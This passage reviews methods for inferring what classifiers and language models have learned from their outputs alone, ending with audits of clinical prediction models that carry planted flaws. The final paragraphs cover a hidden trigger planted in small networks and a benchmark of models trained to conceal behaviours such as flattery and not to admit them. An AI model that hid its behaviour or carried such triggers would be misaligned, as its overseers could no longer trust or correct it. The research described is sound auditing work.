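| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| CLIP, trained on images and captions | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

ResNet-50 with basic training lost almost three quarters of its accuracy when small pieces of the photographs were shuffled. Each piece kept its texture, so shuffling should have done little harm if the network recognised photographs mainly by texture. Burgert and colleagues conclude that it relies mostly on local shape.

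The test does not suppress the cues equally, though. Burgert and colleagues measured that the smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture in an image, while the finer shuffle left only 18% of the shape. A stronger filter might have made texture look more important. Shuffling also creates artificial edges between the pieces, which could lower accuracy for reasons unrelated to shape.

The two versions of ResNet-50 have the same architecture, so architecture cannot explain the difference between them. The difference also does not prove that modern training makes a model use shape in a more human-like way, because such training can include image alterations that resemble the shuffling. Burgert and colleagues mention this possibility.

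The cue a classifier relies on also depends on the task. When Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on medical images, it generally relied more on colour, and when they trained it on satellite and aerial images, it relied more on texture. The reliance on texture makes sense because fields and residential areas have characteristic surface patterns but no fixed outline.

Kim and colleagues built a replacement test with 6,000 images that present shapes and textures separately. They scored each image by where the network ranked the correct category among all its categories, giving 1 point for first place, 1/2 for second and 1/100 for hundredth. They calculated texture preference by dividing the average texture score by the sum of the average texture and shape scores. ResNet-50's texture preference was 0.49 on this test and 0.77 on the original images.

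The scores of 0.77 and 0.49 measure different things, so the second does not correct the first. The original test measured which cue a network follows when both are present, while the new one measures how well it recognises each cue alone. Kim and colleagues also chose categories that CNNs can recognise from a single cue and tried to balance the two cues, so a score near 0.5 partly reflects their selection. The new test is more useful for comparing networks. It detected a greater preference for shape after several kinds of training that should encourage one. With the original images, some of these increases did not appear, but a large one did after adversarial training, which is meant to protect a network from tiny changes to its input and has no obvious connection to shape.

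### The same pieces, arranged differently

A network can recognise an ear or a wheel without using the arrangement of an object's parts. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) tests whether networks use that arrangement, with pairs of images made from the same 16 square pieces. The pieces form a wolf in one order, for example, and an elephant in another. A network gets a point only if it classifies both images correctly. A network guessing among the nine categories would do so about once in 81 attempts.

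The 86 networks tested on the anagrams scored from almost nothing to near the human level. Two vision transformers (networks that can relate distant parts of an image to each other) had almost the same accuracy on ImageNet, 76% and 75%. Yet the one trained on category labels scored 24% on the anagrams, and the one trained to match images with text scored 78%. Training on repainted photographs, which had greatly increased shape bias, made little or no difference to the anagram score. A high shape bias therefore does not show that a network recognises objects by their overall form.

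Familiarity with the style of the images could explain part of the gap. Doshi and colleagues generated the anagrams as paintings in black on a grey background, a style that may be less unusual for a network trained on more varied pictures. They also tested DINOv2, one of the high-scoring networks, by preventing each part of the image from drawing on distant parts at intermediate layers. Its score fell sharply, but it hardly changed when they blocked only information from nearby parts. This supports their interpretation, but an outside observer could not run that experiment.

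### Templates from averaged noise

A classifier has to assign a category to every image, even random noise that contains no object. Borji and Lin (2020), in *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks*, used this to estimate the template a network applies to each category. They gave the network noise images, grouped them by the category it assigned, and averaged each group. The method comes from research on human vision and requires only the network's output labels.

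Averaging noise images to infer how a classifier decides is easiest to understand when the classifier is linear. A linear classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs "yes" if the total is above a threshold. A noise image gets a "yes" when, by chance, enough of its bright pixels fall where the weights are positive and enough of its dark pixels fall where they are negative. Pixels with a weight of zero don't affect the output, so they average out to grey. If the noise at each pixel independently follows the same bell curve, the average of the "yes" images minus the average of all images is proportional to the weights.

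Deep networks are not linear, and averaging can erase features they rely on. Suppose a network outputs "yes" for any vertical line, whether the line is lighter or darker than its surroundings. The light and dark lines would cancel out in the average, leaving a blank template. Borji and Lin therefore describe the templates as a first-order approximation.

They applied the method to a small CNN that classified MNIST digits with 99.2% accuracy. It classified 91.5% of the noise images as "8" and only 326 images as "1". The total number of noise images was ten million according to the published counts, but one million according to the text. People could easily recognise the templates for 0 to 7 as digits.

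Borji and Lin tested how much of the network's decision logic the templates captured by using them to classify real digits, assigning each digit to the template it matched best. This was right 25.8% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. The templates of a linear classifier were right 47.6% of the time, even though they did not look like digits. So a template that makes sense to people does not necessarily describe the classifier better.

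The method worked poorly on more complex images. On ImageNet, templates from the best-performing network classified images correctly 0.18% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing, and 564 of the thousand categories received no noise images. Jagielski and colleagues' copies also agreed least with the original on noise, so a template may describe one training run more than the task.

### Images on which two models disagree

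Accurate classifiers agree on most ordinary images, so it is hard to tell from those images which classifier decides more like a person. In *Controversial Stimuli*, Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020) generated images designed to make two models disagree. For example, model A might detect a 7 and no 3, while model B detects a 3 and no 7. If there is a correct answer about which digits the image contains, at least one model must be wrong. Golan and colleagues used people's judgements as the correct answer.

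They measured how controversial an image was by taking the smallest of four numbers:

c = min{p_A(7), 1 − p_A(3), p_B(3), 1 − p_B(7)},

where p_A(7) is the probability that model A gives to the presence of a 7. If A gives 90% to 7 and 5% to 3, while B gives 80% to 3 and 10% to 7, then c is 0.8. Taking the smallest number ensures that both models are confident and that their answers conflict. Golan and colleagues started with random noise and used gradients to change it until c reached at least 0.75, which was not always possible. For the digits, they estimated the gradients numerically.

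Thirty people rated how likely it was that each digit was present in 720 controversial images and 100 ordinary MNIST images. Golan and colleagues then correlated each person's ratings with the outputs of nine models. Most of the models were discriminative, meaning they had learned only to separate the categories. The best predictor of the ratings was a generative model, which learns what images of each digit look like and picks the digit most likely to have produced the image. When two discriminative models disagreed, the image often looked meaningless to people, so both models were wrong.

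A second experiment with 60 people and seven models used the photographic categories of CIFAR-10. A model that combined both approaches ranked first overall, but it was not significantly better than the adversarially trained networks on the controversial images alone.

Golan and colleagues suggest that human recognition may include a generative element. The model rankings offer only limited support for this, because they depended on the images. On ordinary digits, the discriminative models predicted people's ratings better than the generative ones did. In both experiments, the average ratings of other people predicted a person's ratings better than any model did. Golan and colleagues tested only one trained network for each type of model, so differences between training runs could have affected the rankings.

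### Images at a network's own boundary

If networks and people have similar boundaries, people should disagree about images on a network's boundary. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a diffusion model, which generates an image by gradually removing noise. Gradients from digit classifiers steered the model towards either images for which one classifier gave two digits equal probability or images that two classifiers labelled differently. After exclusions, the data comprised 116,715 answers from 246 people to 19,943 images.

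For close to 80% of the images, people mostly named one or both of the digits that Wei and colleagues had aimed for. People disagreed to some extent about more than half of the images, but each image received only about six answers, so one careless response was enough to count as disagreement.

Wei and colleagues also compared how divided people were over each image with how uncertain the classifiers were. For a classifier called VGG, the rank correlation was only 0.08, so its uncertainty barely predicted which images would divide people most. After further training on people's answers, the correlation rose to 0.74. This shows that a network can learn to predict human disagreement, but it does not describe the original network's boundary. The low starting figure may be partly explained by the images, which Wei and colleagues deliberately chose to be borderline or controversial for classifiers.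 Singh and Pakrashi found higher correlations on ordinary photographs.

Boundary images can also help explain a particular classifier. In *Finding Patterns in Ambiguity*, Gomes, Teixeira and colleagues trained a GAN to produce images that a two-category classifier would classify with low confidence. They generated 15,000 images for each task and kept only those close to the decision boundary, discarding 86% on average. They then grouped the remaining images by their activations in the classifier's second-to-last layer and selected the most central image from each group.

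For a classifier that separated 7s from 1s, all the selected images lacked part of the top of the 7. A second method, which uses gradients to estimate how each pixel affects the answer, indicated that the upper corner of the 7 counted towards "7". Gomes and colleagues suggest that the classifier has difficulty learning this feature. This is plausible because a 7 without its top also looks like a 1 to people. But the images near the boundary were much less realistic than the rest, and the GAN may have caused the missing strokes.

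## What concepts have been read out of language models and text classifiers?

A researcher can turn a picture of a dog into a picture of a cat in small steps, but a sentence changes by whole words, and no natural scale runs from one meaning to another. People who study text models have therefore looked for categories in other ways. Some collect many sentences that a model gives the same label and work out what the sentences have in common. Others borrow experiments from cognitive science, because psychologists have always had to infer people's concepts from their behaviour.

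### Working out what a label means

Some text classifiers available online return only "0" or "1", with no explanation of either label. In *Label Forensics*, Du, Yang and colleagues (2025) try to infer what such labels mean using only the labels a classifier returns.

In this method, a language model first writes sentences around dictionary words, and the investigator groups them by the label the classifier gives them. A second program then rewords each sentence to varying degrees to find how much the wording can change before the label does. In an emotion classifier, "What a wonderful day" might remain "joy" through many rewordings, while "I didn't expect you home" might soon switch from "surprise" to "joy". The investigator selects sentences that keep their label through a lot of rewording, resemble others with the same label and differ from those with other labels. Finally, a language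 model suggests words for what the selected sentences have in common.

Du, Yang and colleagues tested the method on five classifiers. For each label, they generated 100 new sentences from the region of meaning they had identified, and counted how many got the expected label. This consistency averaged 92.24% across the five. It was 91.1% for a classifier with seven emotion labels, 86.6% for one that grades sentiment from 1 to 5, and 96.0% for a spam filter. The descriptions were less uniform in quality:

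| Classifier | Actual label | Inferred description |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion | Joy | joy, cheerfulness |
| Emotion | Fear | fear, danger |
| Emotion | Neutral | standards, balance |
| Sentiment | Very negative | theft, fraud |
| Sentiment | Very positive | successful, happiness |
| Spam | Spam | irrationality, trustlessness |
| Spam | Not spam | brightness, cleanliness |

The method named all the emotions well except "neutral". But it described the spam filter's label for legitimate mail as "brightness, cleanliness", and nobody would guess the label's meaning from that. A likely reason is that legitimate mail includes everything that isn't spam, so it has no particular subject. A sentence about a clean kitchen gets the label, but so would a sentence about almost anything else. The description may therefore reflect what the language model happened to write about more than what the filter responds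 to.

A method can have high consistency and still find only part of a concept. Suppose a spam filter catches messages about lottery prizes, fake parcels and miracle cures. If an investigator's sentences were all about lotteries, the filter could label every rewording "spam", giving 100% consistency, although the sentences missed the other two kinds of spam. Du, Yang and colleagues try to cover a wide range of meanings, but they can only choose among the sentences they have generated.

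Some of the consistency also comes from the method itself, which rewords each sentence only by an amount that lets most versions keep their label. Because it favours stable sentences, the method describes the core of a category but shows little about where the category ends.

Du, Yang and colleagues also examined an undocumented two-label classifier from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. The sentences for label 0 were mostly critical, such as one about a company policy that was "quite nasty to employees". Those for label 1 were mostly favourable, such as one about a "surprisingly delicious" meal. The researchers concluded that it was a sentiment classifier.

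As a check, they compared each label's sentences with those for every label of the five known classifiers, using a similarity score with a maximum of 1. Label 0 was closest to "very negative", at 0.36, and label 1 to "very positive", at 0.32. The margins were small, with "not spam" scoring 0.31 for label 0 and "anger" scoring 0.28 for label 1, an odd match for a favourable label. The conclusion is still plausible, because the two labels matched opposite ends of the same scale. But the comparison covered only five known tasks, and a classifier that separated customers' complaints from their praise might well have given the same result.

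### Chains of choices

A hard label shows whether an item belongs to a category, but not how typical it is. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024), in *Recovering Mental Representations from Large Language Models with Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, estimated typicality from a long series of choices. They asked GPT-4, for example, which of two colours better matched a strawberry, giving each colour as three numbers for hue, saturation and lightness. They then paired the chosen colour with a new one, usually a slight variation on it and occasionally a random colour. After many rounds, the chosen colours should mostly be ones that GPT-4 associates with strawberries.

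In theory, the chain also shows how strong each association is. Let p(x) be the probability that the model's concept of a strawberry gives to colour x. The theory assumes that the model picks a new colour x′ over the current colour x with probability

p(x′) / [p(x′) + p(x)].

Suppose there are only two colours, and red is three times as probable as pink. When the current colour is pink, the model switches to red 75% of the time. When it is red, the model switches to pink 25% of the time. Switches in each direction balance when the chain spends 75% of its time on red and 25% on pink, which is the original three-to-one ratio.

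Zhu, Yan and Griffiths ran four chains of 500 choices for each of six objects: chocolate, a lemon, a strawberry, grass, an eggshell and lavender. They compared the results with colours that people had chosen for the same objects by moving a slider. They also questioned GPT-4 in three other ways: asking for a colour outright, asking whether random colours matched the object, and having it fill in one missing number of a colour at a time.

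The choice chains came closer to people's colours than the other three methods for four of the six objects, but they were still not very close. On a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap, their distances from the human data ranged from 0.81 for lavender to 0.98 for grass. Their average distance was 0.91, compared with 0.95 to 0.96 for the other methods. For strawberries, asking directly for a colour worked better, with a distance of 0.80 compared with 0.93 for the chains.

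These distances probably exaggerate the differences. The comparison divided the range of colours into 1,800 cells, too many to fill reliably with 500 choices. A more basic problem is that similarity to people is an indirect test of whether the method reveals GPT-4's own concept. If GPT-4's concept of grass differed from people's, a chain that recovered it perfectly would score badly.

### Exposing prior expectations

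If someone tells a language model that a man is 30 and asks how long he will live, the answer depends partly on his age and partly on the model's prior, its general expectation about men's lifespans. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, isolated the prior by using each answer to choose the next question. If GPT-4 predicted that the man would live to 78, they picked a random age between 1 and 78, such as 51, asked about a man of that age, and repeated the process with the new prediction. The starting age gradually loses its influence, and the answers come to reflect the prior.

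A simplified case shows why. Suppose a model considers only two lifespans, 60 and 80, and its prior gives them probabilities of 25% and 75%. If the man is over 60, the answer has to be 80. If he is younger, both are possible, and Bayes' rule gives a lifespan of 60 the probability

(0.25/60) / (0.25/60 + 0.75/80) ≈ 31%.

After an answer of 60, the next age is always below 60, and the model switches to 80 in 69% of cases. After an answer of 80, the next age is below 60 three quarters of the time, so the model switches to 60 in about 23% of cases. Switches in the two directions are equally common when a quarter of the answers are 60, which matches the prior, because 25% of 69% and 75% of 23% are both about 17%.

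Zhu and Griffiths ran 100 chains of 12 steps for each quantity. In one task, GPT-4 received the results of ten coin flips and estimated how many of the next 100 would be heads, which set the odds for the next ten flips. The estimates drifted towards 0 and 100, as people's do in similar experiments. GPT-4's most common answers for six everyday quantities, including the running times of films and the baking times of cakes, also matched people's. The distributions of answers differed most for the reigns of pharaohs, where GPT-4's were more realistic. People tend to overestimate these reigns because they have modern lifespans in mind. Zhu and Griffiths made all these comparisons by eye because the human data were available only as graphs.

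A better test is whether the recovered prior predicts new answers. Zhu and Griffiths tried this with questions about how strongly a protein switches a gene on or off, and found that the recovered prior helped only a little. For proteins that switch genes on, its predictions had a correlation of 0.86 with GPT-4's answers, compared with 0.85 for a prior in which all strengths are equally likely. For proteins that switch genes off, the recovered prior raised the correlation from 0.72 to 0.79, but the typical error also rose slightly, from 0.26 to 0.27.

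They also applied the method to possible future events. GPT-4's median date for superhuman AI was 2042, compared with 2047 in a 2023 survey of experts. The similarity is hard to interpret because GPT-4 may have learned such forecasts from its training text.

Both kinds of chain depend on the model sampling its answers in the right proportions. In the example with two lifespans, a model that always gave its most probable answer would output 80 every time, and an observer would wrongly conclude that its prior ruled out 60. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) re-examines the estimation of proportions with this problem in mind, and proposes a way to tell whether a model samples its answers or decides deterministically. Zhu and Griffiths also say that their method's key assumption is that language models behave like approximate Bayesian reasoners.

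### Dimensions from odd-one-out choices

Researchers use chains of choices to examine one concept at a time. To map the relationships among many concepts, they often show three objects and ask which is the odd one out. The third object determines which similarities matter. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) gives the example of a tomato and milk, which go together as food if the third object is a table. If the third object is wine, milk may go with wine instead, because both are drinks.

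A computer can turn such choices into a set of dimensions. It gives each object a weight on every dimension, multiplies two objects' weights on each dimension, and adds up the products to get their similarity. Suppose the dimensions are "food" and "drink". A tomato has the weights 1 and 0, milk and wine both have 1 and 1, and a table has 0 and 0. Among a tomato, milk and a table, the table is the odd one out, because tomato and milk have a similarity of 1 and the table has a similarity of 0 to both. Among a tomato, milk and wine, the tomato is the odd one out, because milk and wine have a similarity of 2 and the tomato has a similarity of only 1 to each. The computer starts with unnamed dimensions and adjusts the weights until they predict as many choices as possible. People then name each dimension by looking at the objects with the highest weights on it.

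Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, did this for 1,854 everyday objects. They collected 4.7 million choices each from ChatGPT-3.5, which read descriptions of the objects, and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, which saw photographs. Each model's choices covered only 0.44% of the possible sets of three objects. They compared the results with an existing collection of 4.7 million human choices, and tested how well the dimensions predicted held-back choices. Guessing would be right a third of the time. The ceiling in the table is the best score any prediction could achieve, given that answers to the same question vary.

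| Who chose | Correct predictions | Ceiling | Share of ceiling reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 56.7% | 65.1% | 87.1% |
| Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 | 63.4% | 73.8% | 85.9% |
| People | 64.1% | 67.2% | 95.4% |

The models' choices are therefore far from arbitrary, and a fairly small number of dimensions explains most of what can be predicted about them. Du, Fu and colleagues kept 66 dimensions for each model because earlier researchers had found 66 for people, so the matching number is not evidence that the models resemble people.

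People and both models shared many of the dimensions, including ones for animals, food, electronics and transport. Some dimensions, such as "red", "white" and "tubular", appeared only in the human data, while others, such as "headwear", "livestock" and "frozen treats", appeared only in the models. People seem to rely more on how things look, while the models divide objects into narrower categories. ChatGPT-3.5 may rely less on appearance because it worked only from descriptions. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) found a related gap across about 4,442 words. Language models' ratings were close to people's for features unrelated to the senses or movement, but much less close for features that depend on them.

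Du, Fu and colleagues also checked whether the structure they derived from choices resembled the structure inside a model, using open models so that they could access internal activity. For 48 objects, they compared the similarities implied by each model's choices with those in its activity. The correlation was 0.55 for Llama 3.1 and 0.38 for Qwen2-VL, a model that also accepts images. The dimensions therefore summarise a model's choices well but are only a rough guide to its internal representation. Qwen2-VL's choices also resembled people's much more than its internal activity did, with correlations of 0.70 and 0.42. Judging Qwen2-VL by its choices alone would therefore overestimate how human-like its representation was, at least by this measure.

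### Does the structure survive a change of task?

If a model has a stable concept of a lizard, different ways of asking about lizards should give compatible results. Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023), in *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models*, tested this with 15 tools and 15 reptiles and amphibians. They used three tasks: listing an object's features, choosing which of two objects is more similar to a third, and rating the similarity of two objects from 1 to 7. They calculated the distances between all 30 objects from each task's results, then measured how much of the variation in one task's distances could be explained by another's.

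| Tasks compared | People | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Features and three-object choices | 96% | 72% |
| Features and ratings | 84% | Under 50% |
| Three-object choices and ratings | 72% | Under 50% |

The human results agreed well with each other, even though the features came from Dutch-speaking Belgians and the other answers from Americans, but GPT-3's results did not. Suresh and colleagues suggest that people have a core of conceptual knowledge that stays much the same across tasks, whereas a language model computes each word's meaning from the surrounding text and may have no such core.

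GPT-3's incoherence may simply mean that it was bad at using a seven-point scale. Its features and three-object choices agreed with each other as well as the least similar pair of human tasks did, so most of the incoherence came from its ratings. Those ratings explained only 51% of the variation in people's ratings, while its features explained 89% of the variation in people's features. From the answers alone, an observer cannot easily tell whether the concept has changed or the model has trouble with the task.

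Small changes in a question can also change a model's answers. When GPT-3 listed features freely, it produced 786 pairings of an object with a feature, but when Suresh and colleagues asked about every possible pairing, it answered yes to 7,845. Some increase is natural, because nobody lists everything they know about an object, but the two sets of answers would give very different pictures of what GPT-3 associates with each object. Having models reason step by step brought their answers closer to people's, but made only some of the models more coherent across tasks.

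In *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) used the three-object task to test a much larger set of newer models. They collected 35,000 choices about 128 objects from each of 77 models with publicly available weights. The best predictor of a human-like structure was whether developers had trained the model to follow instructions. This training may have changed the models' concepts or made them better at answering the question, and these effects cannot be distinguished from the choices alone.

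Several open models matched people better than GPT-5.4 did, despite scoring much lower on standard tests of ability. FastText, a far simpler and older system that stores one fixed list of numbers for each word, also did notably well. Studdiford and colleagues compared the models on a single task, so they did not test whether newer models are more coherent than GPT-3 across tasks.

Some evidence suggests that the format still matters in newer models. *The in-context inductive biases of vision-language models differ across modalities* (2025) describes a test in which one object differs from the rest in shape and another in colour. Among a red ball, a red cube and a blue ball, for example, either the cube or the blue ball could be the odd one out. With four or more objects, the model's preferences were fairly consistent. With only three, it favoured the odd shape more strongly, and the effect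 of presenting the objects as images rather than text was reversed. The researchers found no explanation. This is a problem for the standard task, which always uses three objects. Researchers still use that task with multimodal models. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026), for example, includes one form of the question that asks for an immediate answer and another that asks for reasoning first.

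### Categories learned from examples in the prompt

A language model can also classify items into categories that are new to it when the prompt includes labelled examples, which is called in-context learning. Zhao, Nguyen and Grover (2024) mapped the resulting decision boundaries in *Probing the Decision Boundaries of In-context Learning in Large Language Models*. Their examples were pairs of numbers with labels such as "Foo" and "Bar". Each pair is a point on a plane, so the researchers could ask the model to label every point on a 50-by-50 grid and colour the grid by answer.

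In the simplest task, a straight line separated the two categories. Standard classifiers, such as a small neural network, produced a smooth boundary. Six language models, including GPT-4o, were given 128 examples in the prompt and produced ragged boundaries, with isolated patches of one label inside the region of the other. Larger models were generally more accurate, but their boundaries were not clearly smoother. Giving Llama 2 more examples, up to 256, did not remove the patches. An observer who searched for the boundary by repeated halving, as in the blood-test example, could easily miss them.

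The boundary also depended on details that should make no difference. Reordering the same 32 examples moved Llama 3's boundary, and changing the label names changed the models' answers. Storing Llama 2's weights less precisely flipped its answers mainly where it had been close to undecided. This method therefore maps the boundary of a model together with a particular prompt, and another prompt may produce a different boundary.

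Part of the raggedness may come from the format of the task. The models received the numbers as text, and Cacioli's results show that the way people write numbers can affect how a language model represents them. Zhao, Nguyen and Grover also tested real text classification, but they gave the model only two coordinates derived from each text, so the result does not show how ragged the boundaries are when a model reads the text.

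Training Llama 3 on many other classification tasks smoothed its boundaries, but training it on the 128 examples themselves did not. Even training only on tasks with straight boundaries gave smoother boundaries on tasks with curved ones and on tasks with three or four categories. The researchers also smoothed the boundary by adding examples to the prompt. They repeatedly found the points about which the model was least certain and added them with their correct labels. This made the boundary smoother and the model more accurate than adding the same number of random points did.

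## How well can an auditor describe a model after only querying it?

Researchers who infer a language model's concept of grass from its answers have no record of that concept to check their results against. They can avoid this problem by changing a model in a known way and testing whether an auditor with black-box access finds the change. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (Liu and Yang, 2026) did this with models that predict stroke patients' outcomes.

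### A blinded audit with planted flaws

Liu and Yang used data from the International Stroke Trial, a study of 19,435 patients in 36 countries. They trained models on the patients who joined first and set aside the 7,686 who joined later. Each model used 25 facts about a patient, such as age, blood pressure and drowsiness, to predict either death within six months or "death or dependency", which also counts survivors who depend on others. They trained four kinds of model, ranging from logistic regression to neural networks, for each outcome, making eight models in total.

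They then made three copies of each model and planted one flaw in each copy. One copy underestimated the risk for a subgroup, such as women who had lost half their field of vision. Another reversed an established risk factor, so that, for example, being drowsy lowered the predicted risk. The third had a sudden step in risk at an arbitrary age, blood pressure or delay since the stroke. With the originals, this made 32 models, 24 of them flawed.

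GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, audited each model three times in separate sessions. Its only tool ran calculations and returned the audited model's predictions for patients that GPT-6 Astra invented. It typically used the tool 12 times per run and could test many patients each time. In the prompt, GPT-6 Astra was asked for a surrogate of the model, a list of its problems and a list of any unexpected relationships in it. It was told the three kinds of problem but not that anyone had planted one. Liu and Yang fixed the judging rules before the first run, and a program applied them.

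The three requests separately test whether an auditor can describe a model, find its faults, and learn about the world from it. GPT-6 Astra described the models well and found nearly all the planted flaws, but most of the relationships it inferred from the models did not hold in later patients.

### Describing a model with a surrogate

A surrogate can both copy a model and describe it, because its formula shows how each input affects the prediction.

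For example, one of the steps Liu and Yang planted in a model that predicted death or dependency added 1.0 to the log-odds for every patient over 69, enough to raise a 27% risk to 50%. There is no medical reason for such a jump at 70.

An auditor can find the step by inventing a patient and changing only the age. Suppose the model returns these answers:

| Age | 68 | 69 | 70 | 71 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
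| Log-odds | −0.60 | −0.55 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

The other years add 0.05 each, but the year from 69 to 70 adds 1.05. Repeating the test with other invented patients shows whether the jump affects everyone or only some.

The auditor then has to express this as a formula. Liu and Yang allowed straight-line terms, products of two inputs, and "hinges". A hinge such as max(age − 69, 0) is zero up to age 69 and then rises by one each year. Two hinges make a step:

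log-odds = −4 + 0.05 × age + max(age − 69, 0) − max(age − 70, 0).

At 69, both hinges are 0. At 70, the first is 1 and the second is still 0. After that they rise together, so the difference between them stays at 1. The formula reproduces all four answers and makes predictions the auditor can test, such as log-odds of 1.0 at age 80. A surrogate with only a straight line for age would misdescribe the jump as a steeper slope.

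Liu and Yang measured how well each surrogate matched its model with R², the share of the variation in the model's log-odds that the surrogate reproduces. GPT-6 Astra's surrogates had a mean R² of 0.976, compared with 0.959 for a simpler surrogate that the researchers fitted by a standard method. GPT-6 Astra's log-odds were off by 0.126 on average, enough to change a 50% risk by about 3 percentage points. The logistic regressions were the easiest models to describe, with a mean R² of 0.995, and the neural networks were the hardest, at 0.941.

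These descriptions were accurate but too long for a clinician to understand at a glance. They had a median of 128 terms, compared with 42 in the standard surrogate.

A high R² also does not guarantee that a surrogate captures a model's faults. The standard surrogate had no term for any of the eight planted subgroups, yet its R² was at least 0.904 for every model. The subgroups contained only 6% to 13% of patients, so errors on them barely affected R².

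### Finding the faults

GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs (96%). All three failures were on the same model, in which Liu and Yang had reversed the effect of visuospatial disorder, a difficulty in judging where things are. This reversal was the smallest of the eight. The three runs on each model always agreed, so it is better to count the result as 23 of 24 flaws found than to treat the 72 runs as independent tests.

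A program that Liu and Yang wrote for this task found all 24. They knew which kinds of flaw to look for when they wrote it, and they gave it a list of established risk factors, which GPT-6 Astra had to supply from its own knowledge. The prompt also told GPT-6 Astra about the kinds of flaw, so the study does not show how well either would find a kind it had not been designed or told to look for, which is where a general auditor would be most useful.

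GPT-6 Astra also reported many other problems. Of its 1,132 reports, a program could check 1,089 by querying the audited model. A reported step or subgroup generally had to change the model's average log-odds by at least 0.25 to pass, and 60% of the reports failed. Liu and Yang had expected at most 10% to fail, so they looked more closely at the failures afterwards:

| Result of checking the report | Reports | Share |
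|---|---|---|
| Passed | 434 | 40% |
| Present in the model, but too small to pass | 412 | 38% |
| Present for at least 5% of patients, but not on average | 79 | 7% |
| Not found | 164 | 15% |

Most of the failed reports therefore described something real. Nearly all of those in the second row were small steps in tree-based models, whose predictions change in steps by design. The median step was 0.15, enough to raise a 50% risk to 54%. Whether such a step counts as a problem is a matter of judgement. The category had no minimum size, so some of the steps were trivial.

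The long lists make the audits harder to use. GPT-6 Astra reported more problems per run on the clean models (17.3 on average) than on the flawed ones (10.0), so the length of the list is a poor guide to whether a model is sound. The order was more helpful, since the planted flaw came first in 68 of the 69 successful runs. But 21 of the 24 runs on clean models also listed at least one problem, and in 11 of them the program could not find the first problem in the model. A user would need to check even the first item, which they can do with more queries and no patient data.

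### Learning about patients from a model

A model trained on thousands of patients might have learned something that doctors don't know. GPT-6 Astra found 601 relationships in the clean models that were not on the researchers' list of established risk factors. Liu and Yang tested each one in the patients who joined the trial later. A relationship held if it had the predicted direction after adjustment for the other inputs and was statistically significant.

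They compared these relationships with random pairs of inputs and with the strongest candidates from a regression scan, an automatic search of the training data that uses no language model. They repeated the comparison using only the relationships that had passed the same test in the training data.

| Source | Held in later patients | Held, if they had passed in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 68 of 601 (11%) | 34 of 103 (33%) |
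| Regression scan | 28 of 101 (28%) | 25 of 82 (30%) |
| Random pairs | 20 of 348 (6%) | 2 of 17 (12%) |

The first column favours the scan, because the scan proposed only its strongest candidates. The second column is a fairer comparison, and the two did about equally well on it. Several models often contained the same relationship, so each is counted once per outcome. On that count, 19 of GPT-6 Astra's relationships passed both tests, and the scan had already found 16 of them. Reading the models therefore added little to what a simple search of the data could find.

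GPT-6 Astra may still have read the models correctly, because a model can learn patterns that are only noise in its training data. An earlier study by the same researchers, *Computation, not weight access* (Liu and Yang, 2026), shows this more directly. They trained neural networks on simulated patients, so they knew the exact rule behind every outcome. GPT-6 Astra correctly reported small effects in the networks that were absent from the rule. Three networks trained on different samples from the same group of patients all learned the same interaction between two laboratory values, although the rule did not contain it. An auditor therefore cannot treat agreement between such models as evidence that a relationship is real.

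The same distinction applies to surrogates, which may faithfully reproduce a model's errors (*Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, 2026). In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) found several surrogates that matched a neural network closely but predicted the real outcomes less well than a linear model trained directly on the data.

### Does it help to see the weights?

An auditor with white-box access can see a model's weights and internal activity. Liu and Yang gave GPT-6 Astra the weights of the two clean neural networks and repeated the audits. The mean R² was 0.951, compared with 0.947 from queries alone.

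Their simulated study, which used networks with up to 38,401 weights, also found no measurable benefit from access to the weights. The ability to run calculations mattered much more. With a tool for running them, GPT-6 Astra recovered the planted relationship in all 39 runs that had one, whether the tool gave it the weights or only the predictions. Without the tool, it had to read the weights as text. It still succeeded in all 12 runs on networks with 353 weights, but with 3,457 weights it recovered one of the two planted relationships in only one of three attempts.

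*Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks* (Nusrat and Nusrat, 2026) tested how much an auditor can learn from a network's weights without running any code. The small networks in the study screened radiotherapy requests and referred to a specialist any that broke one of four rules. From the weights, Claude Opus 5.5, a language model from Anthropic, named the faulty rule in 16 of 18 flawed networks but cleared only 2 of 5 healthy ones. When it could query a network with up to 150 requests of its own, it found most kinds of flaw faster. The exception was a hidden trigger that affected only requests with a missing structure and a target volume between 212 and 216 cubic centimetres, about one eightieth of the permitted range. Claude found one of three such triggers from the weights.

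Black-box methods have also done well on language models. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to have a hidden behaviour, such as flattery or opposition to AI regulation, and not to admit it. Another language model then investigated each one and made ten guesses about its behaviour. At least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs when the investigator could only chat with the model. This rose to between 51.6% and 58.0% with the three best tools, all black-box tools that used an additional model to write many varied prompts. Tools that examined the model's internal activity did less well, partly because the investigator often failed to turn their output into a correct guess.

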